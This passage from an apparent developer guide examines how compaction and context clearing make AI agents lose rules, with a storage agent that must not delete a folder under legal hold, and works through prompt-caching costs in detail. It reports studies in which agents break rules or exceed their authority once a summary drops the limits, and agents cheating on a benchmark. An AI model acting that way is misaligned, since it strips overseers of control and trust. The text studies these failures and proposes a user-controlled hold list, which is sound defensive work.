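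Anthropic tells developers that preserving thinking blocks has no negative effect on performance, yet warns on its context editing page that irrelevant content makes the model lose focus. Both can be true if most old thinking stays relevant, but Anthropic has published no test of this.

### A reason noted at step 5

Suppose that at step 5 the storage agent opens a file and finds the note saying that the company must keep the folder for a court case. It decides in its thinking to leave the folder alone. At step 40, it goes back over the remaining folders to see whether it missed any.

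The agent's decision not to delete the folder added no call to the history, whereas deleting it would have added one. The only traces of the decision are the note, in an old tool result, and the agent's thought about it.

| What the harness has cleared by step 40 | The note | The decision to leave the folder |
|---|---|---|
| Old tool results | Gone | Still in the thinking |
| Thinking from earlier turns | Still in the history | Gone, unless the agent also wrote it in visible text |
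| Both | Gone | Gone |
| The whole history, in favour of a summary | Only if the summary includes it | Only if the summary includes it |

With the default settings for clearing tool results, the note would disappear at request 28. If the agent then listed the folder again without opening the file, it would get the same harmless-looking listing as before.

Summaries are particularly likely to lose prohibitions. Salle and colleagues examined 269 instructions that real users gave to coding agents before a compaction. The next summary left out 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 36.8% of those about what not to do or touch. In a benchmark that gave the agent three rules against cheating, the first summary dropped about one of them on average and the tenth about two, even though the summary prompt asked for constraints that should persist. GPT-5.3-Codex lost an average of 2.73 of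 the three rules per summary, while Opus 4.6 lost 0.51.

A summary prompt that asks specifically for safety rules doesn't solve the problem either. When *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) tested one with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 53% of the rules remained after the first summary and 10% after the fifth.

Such a loss changes the agent's actions only if the model would have behaved badly without the rule. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule, a long series of ordinary tasks and then a request that broke the rule, such as emailing a contract to someone outside the company. No model broke the rule while it was in context, but after one compaction they broke it in 30% of episodes. The violation rate was 0% when an independent model found that the rule had survived in the compacted text, and 38% when it had not.

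The loss was much larger for a company's own rules, such as a spending limit, than for things the models avoid anyway, such as revealing private data. The court case is more like a spending limit, because nothing in its training would teach the model that this folder matters. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) found the same pattern. Agents exceeded their authority 87% of the time when the compacted history left out the limits on what they could do, and never when it kept them.

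Both papers studied rules that someone had given the agent, and neither tested agents that had found the reason for caution themselves. A reason that appears only in the agent's thinking seems at least as easy to lose, since no user ever stated it, but this is an inference. Agents can also break a rule without having lost it. In Salle and colleagues' runs, the cheating began before the first compaction.

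### Recording a constraint where clearing can't reach it

Developers can put rules they know in advance in the system prompt. In Chen's test of three models, compaction caused no extra violations of rules placed there, because the harness preserves the system prompt. Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the same rules came in a user message and by 45 points when they came from the agent's memory.

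Reasons that the agent discovers during a run need to be stored in a different place. The storage agent could have a `hold_folder` tool that adds a folder and a reason to a list outside the conversation. The `commit_delete` tool would then refuse to delete any folder on that list. This works even if nothing from step 5 remains in the agent's context and it tries to delete the folder without thinking first.

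The harness can also put the list back into the model's input after each compaction. Chen tried this with rules, which added about 47 tokens, and the violation rate returned to 0%. A list of 50 entries that size would take up about 2,350 tokens, compared with the 39,200 tokens of old thinking in the example run.

Saving the reasons to a file and hoping the agent rereads it is less reliable. Salle and colleagues had the harness write the full history to disk before each compaction and tell the agent where to find it. This didn't improve results for any model on any benchmark, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on PaperBench fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

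A permanent record can go out of date, just as the notes about the locks did. Each entry should therefore include its evidence, its date and who can lift it:

> Leave `/archive/contracts-2023` alone. According to `hold.txt`, the company has been asked to keep this folder for a court case. I found the file at step 5 on 12 November. Only the user can lift this hold.

The file name lets the agent check at step 40 whether the note is still there. The last sentence keeps the agent from lifting the hold on its own, for example because a later web page or email claims that the case is over. The tool should also accept a release only from the user, since an agent that can clear its own list can clear it by mistake.

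## What does reasoning between steps do to the prompt cache and the bill?

Prompt caching makes old reasoning cheap to send back. In the example 50-step run, Claude Opus 5.5 writes 40,000 tokens of thinking for $0.80. Sending that thinking back on later requests costs another $0.38 with caching, or $3.92 without it. The saving lasts only as long as the beginning of each request stays the same, so raising the effort setting once, late in the run, can cost as much as 38 steps of thinking.

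### How prompt caching works

Before a model writes anything, the server computes internal values for every token in the request, which the model uses to generate its response. The values for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if two requests begin with the same 128,000 tokens, the values for those tokens are the same. The provider can store them in a prompt cache after the first request and load them for the second.

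For the same reason, changing one token alters the values for every token after it. If a harness changes the last line of a long request, the server can reuse almost all of the stored values. If it puts a new timestamp in the first line, the server has to process the whole request again. A request is a cache hit if its beginning is in the cache and a miss otherwise.

Agents benefit more from prompt caching than most programs do, because each request repeats the previous one and adds a step at the end. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, Claude receives the tool definitions first, then the system prompt, then the messages. The developer marks a breakpoint in the request, and the server stores everything up to it under a fingerprint computed from that content. A later request can reuse the stored content only if it matches exactly. With automatic caching, the breakpoint moves to the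 end of the newest message on each request. A developer can't put a breakpoint on a thinking block, but the server caches the block along with the tool result that follows it.

The cache lasts five minutes by default, and each use restarts the five minutes at no charge. They start when a request begins, so they include the time the model spends thinking. If a response takes four minutes, the next request has to start within about a minute after it ends. An agent that thinks at length and then runs slow tests can therefore lose its cache even if the cached text hasn't changed.

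A one-hour cache avoids this but costs more to write, which would add about $0.50 to the example run. After about request 30, a single pause long enough for the five-minute cache to expire would cost more than that.

### What the example run costs

Anthropic's *Pricing* gives these rates for Opus 5.5, as of November 2026:

| Tokens | Price per million |
|---|---|
| Input without caching | $4.00 |
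| Input written to the five-minute cache | $5.00 |
| Input read from the cache | $0.20 |
| Output, including thinking | $20.00 |

Cache reads cost 5% of the normal input price on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and 2.5% on Fable 5.1 and 5.2. On most other Claude models, they cost 10%.

Anthropic charges for a thinking token as output when the model writes it, as a cache write when the harness first sends it back, and as a cache read on each request after that. At these prices, thinking tokens from step 1 of the run cost 20 + 5 + 48 × 0.20 = $34.60 per million in total. Without caching, they would cost 20 + 49 × 4 = $216 per million.

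Over the whole run, the harness sends back 39,200 tokens of thinking for the first time and rereads old thinking 940,800 tokens' worth:

39,200 × $5 / 1,000,000 + 940,800 × $0.20 / 1,000,000 = $0.196 + $0.188 = $0.38

The table uses the same method for every part of the run and counts the final reply as the same length as a tool call.

| Part of the run | With caching | Without caching |
|---|---|---|
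| Starting prompt | $0.30 | $4.00 |
| Thinking | $1.18 | $4.72 |
| Tool calls | $0.30 | $1.18 |
| Tool results | $0.96 | $9.80 |
| Whole run | $2.74 | $19.70 |

Old thinking fills 23% of the last request, but thinking accounts for 43% of the bill with caching. Most of that 43% is the cost of generating the thinking, so a developer saves more by having the model think less than by removing old thinking from the prompt.

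The price of cache reads strongly affects the cost of long runs. Opus 5.5's input and output prices are 20% below Opus 5's, but Anthropic estimates that typical workloads cost 40% less on the newer model. The example run also costs 40% less, at $2.74 on Opus 5.5 compared with the $4.55 it would cost on Opus 5, whose cache reads cost $0.50 per million tokens.

No setting strictly caps what a whole run spends on thinking. The `max_tokens` limit is strict, but Anthropic notes that it applies to each request separately. Fifty requests with a limit of 16,000 tokens each could produce 800,000 output tokens, which would cost $16 on Opus 5.5. The example run produces 50,000. The effort setting controls the total only loosely.

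Haiku 5.5's price also depends on the length of the request. Once a request exceeds 100,000 tokens, every token in it costs five times as much, including those the server reads from the cache. The example run exceeds that limit at request 28, but would not do so until request 38 without old thinking in the history.

### What breaks the cache

Thinking settings affect the cache because the server writes them into the prompt. According to Anthropic's *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, they come before the developer's content. Changing the effort level therefore changes the beginning of the prompt, even if the harness leaves every message the same.

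| Change | What the server has to process again |
|---|---|
| Different thinking mode or thinking budget | All messages, and on some models the tools and system prompt |
| Different effort setting | The same |
| A thinking block that the API drops | Everything from that block onwards |
| Cleared thinking or tool results | Everything from the first cleared item onwards |
| An edit to an earlier message | Everything from the edit onwards |
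| Forcing a tool call, or ceasing to | All messages |
| Different tool definitions | Everything |
| A different model | Everything |

Anthropic shows the effect of changing the thinking budget with a short conversation on Sonnet 4.6. The first request wrote 1,370 tokens to the cache, and the second read them all back. For the third, the developer raised the budget from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, and the server read nothing from the cache and wrote the same 1,370 tokens again.

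A similar script tests the effort setting on Opus 5. It sends the opening of *Pride and Prejudice* three times, asking first about the tone, then the characters, then the setting. The first request wrote 3,546 tokens to the cache and the second read them. Before the third, the script lowered the effort from high to medium, and the server wrote all 3,546 tokens again, even though the novel's text hadn't changed.

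These are single printed runs, which show a rule but don't measure how often it applies. The sums are also tiny. Rewriting 3,546 tokens on Opus 5 costs only about two cents. The cost grows with the history, so the same change costs far more at the end of a long run.

The row on forced tool calls applies to the method described earlier, in which the harness makes the model call a "think" tool after a risky result. On Sonnet 5, forcing that call at request 38 would add about $0.25 if the cache still covered the whole starting prompt.

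When a model keeps only the current turn's reasoning, each new user message invalidates part of the cache, because the server removes the earlier thinking and has to cache the calls and results that followed it again. On Sonnet 4.5, a user message just before request 38 would add about $0.26.

Several changes leave the cache intact:

- The harness sends thinking blocks back unchanged, and the model can read them.
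- The harness adds a sentence to the newest message.
- The harness adds a system message partway through the conversation, on models that allow it.
- The harness changes the effort through such a message, on models with per-message effort.
- The harness states a setting that was already the default.

A developer can check this in the `usage` part of each response. At request 38 of the example run, `cache_read_input_tokens` should be 128,000 and `cache_creation_input_tokens` should be 3,000. If the first figure is zero and the second is 131,000, something near the start of the prompt has changed. Anthropic also offers a diagnostic feature that compares consecutive requests and reports where they diverge.

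### The price of thinking harder at one step

Suppose the storage agent reaches a dangerous decision at request 38, and the harness raises the ordinary effort setting for that request. In the worst case, the server writes all 131,000 tokens to the cache, although it could have read 128,000 of them. The difference is

128,000 × ($5.00 − $0.20) / 1,000,000 = $0.61

An ordinary step's 800 thinking tokens cost $0.016 to write, so the effort change costs as much as the thinking in 38 steps. The extra cost may be a little lower on Opus 5.5, because Anthropic lists Opus 5 and earlier models as the ones on which an effort change can also affect the tools and system prompt. If the 20,000-token starting prompt stayed cached, the extra cost would be $0.52. Even so, Anthropic advises developers to assume that any change to the main effort setting invalidates the whole cache.

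If the agent writes 4,000 tokens of thinking at that step instead of 800, the extra 3,200 tokens cost about $0.09, including sending them back until the end of the run. Changing the setting would cost seven times as much.

Going back to medium effort at request 39 usually costs little. On most models each effort level has its own cache, according to Anthropic, so the server can still find the history it stored at request 37. But if the agent thought for a long time at request 38, that cache may have expired. The server would then write the history again, and the two changes together would cost $1.24.

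Setting effort per message avoids rewriting the cache. When a Claude Code user changes the effort level during a session, the cache stays usable on Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and the Fable models from 5.1 on, if the user connects with an API key or a Claude subscription. On most other models, and on Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, the model processes the whole conversation again without the cache on the next request. Claude Code asks the user to confirm such a change if the cache is still usable.

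A sentence in the newest message adds only a few tokens, as long as the harness leaves it in the history. The table shows what each method adds at request 38 on Opus 5.5, excluding the extra thinking.

| Method | Added cost |
|---|---|
| A sentence in the newest message | Less than $0.01 |
| Per-message effort | Less than $0.01 |
| A "think" tool that the model chooses to call | About $0.03, for one more request |
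| The ordinary effort setting, for one request | $0.61, or $1.24 if the older cache expires |

A harness can combine the two cheapest methods by raising the effort for one response and adding a sentence about what to check. Raising the effort from the first request avoids the cache rewrite but pays for more thinking at harmless steps. If it doubled the thinking throughout the run and the number of steps stayed the same, it would add $1.18.

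### When clearing old reasoning pays

Clearing old reasoning reduces the number of tokens the server reads on later requests, but it breaks the cache at the point where the first reasoning was removed. The server then has to store the history after that point again, so clearing saves money only if enough requests follow.

Let C be the number of tokens that the harness clears, and K the number of older tokens after the first cut that it keeps. Let w be the price of writing a token to the cache and r the price of reading one. The clearing request costs K(w − r) more than it would have, less the Cr it saves straight away. Each later request saves Cr. The number of further requests needed to break even is therefore

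(K / C) × (w − r) / r − 1

Suppose a designer clears the thinking of the first 36 steps at request 38 and keeps the latest thought. That removes 28,800 tokens. The calls and results from the same steps come to 79,200 tokens, which the server has to write to the cache again. On Opus 5.5, the break-even point is

(79,200 / 28,800) × (5.00 − 0.20) / 0.20 − 1 = 2.75 × 24 − 1 = 65 requests

Only 12 requests remain, so clearing would add about $0.31 to the run's cost. The run would have to be more than twice as long to recover the cost of clearing.

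When cache reads are cheaper, clearing saves less on each request, so it takes more requests to break even. Clearing breaks even after about 31 requests on Opus 5, where cache reads cost 10% of the input price, and after about 134 on Fable 5.2, where they cost 2.5%.

The calculation assumes that the cache still covers the starting prompt. The server looks back only 20 blocks from a breakpoint for a stored entry, so late in a run the harness needs a second breakpoint at the end of the starting prompt. The calculation also assumes that the API can clear the thinking. Anthropic's setting counts turns, so it does nothing in a run that is all one turn. If a user message started a new turn at request 38, the API could clear the latest thought too, and the break-even point would be about 63 requests.

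Other ways of shortening the history recover their cost sooner.

| Method on Opus 5.5 | Tokens removed | Requests to break even | Requests left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear old thinking at request 38 | 28,800 | 65 | 12 |
| Clear old tool results at request 28 | 48,000 | 14 | 22 |
| Replace the history with a 3,000-token summary at request 38 | 108,000 | 4 | 12 |

Clearing tool results does better because they take up more of the history, so each clearing removes more and leaves less to store again. It still saves only about $0.08 by the end of the run, and two or three extra requests to reopen files would cancel that saving. For this reason, Anthropic provides a `clear_at_least` setting, which leaves the history and cache intact if the API can't remove the number of tokens the developer specifies.

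A summary recovers its cost fastest because almost none of the old history has to be cached again. In Claude Code, the request that produces the summary repeats the existing conversation, so it can read most of its input from the cache. Its main cost is writing the summary, about $0.06 for 3,000 tokens. That figure doesn't include any harm caused if the summary omits a rule.

The best time to clear old thinking is when the cache has already expired. After a long pause, the server has to process the whole history anyway, so clearing 28,800 tokens immediately saves $0.144 without invalidating a live cache. Claude Code's March 2026 change was based on this reasoning, but a bug in it caused repeated cache misses.

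A run that is about to fill its context window may need its old thinking cleared, even if that raises the bill. But on models with a one-million-token window, the example run still has most of the window free at step 50, and clearing its old thinking to save money would raise the bill.

### Caching with OpenAI's models

Returning the reasoning can help the cache. OpenAI reported in its 2025 cookbook that switching from its older Completions API to the Responses API raised cache utilisation from 40% to 80% in its tests. It gave no details of the tasks or the number of runs.

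OpenAI charged 75% less for cached input on o4-mini. With 40% of the input in the cache, a developer pays 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 70% of the full input price. With 80% in the cache, the developer pays 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 40%. Raising the cached share from 40% to 80% therefore cuts the input bill by about 43% if the amount of input stays the same. Returned reasoning adds to the input, so the real saving would be somewhat smaller.

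According to the same guide, dropping a turn's reasoning, as the API did for o3 and o4-mini, causes a partial cache miss when the next turn starts. This probably also happens with GPT-5.5, but it shouldn't with GPT-5.6 because that model keeps earlier reasoning by default.

In 2025, OpenAI cached only prompts longer than 1,024 tokens, whereas Anthropic's minimum for its newest models is 512. The discount on o4-mini's cached input was also smaller than the 95% Anthropic now gives on Opus 5.5. A smaller discount makes old reasoning more expensive to keep, so clearing it saves money sooner, and the break-even figures for Claude don't apply to o4-mini.

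OpenAI's prices and rules have changed with each generation of models, so a developer should use the current ones in the same formulas. OpenAI reports the number of cached input tokens in each response as `cached_tokens`. To test whether changing the reasoning effort breaks the cache, a developer can send the same long history three times, change the effort before the third request, and see whether that number drops.
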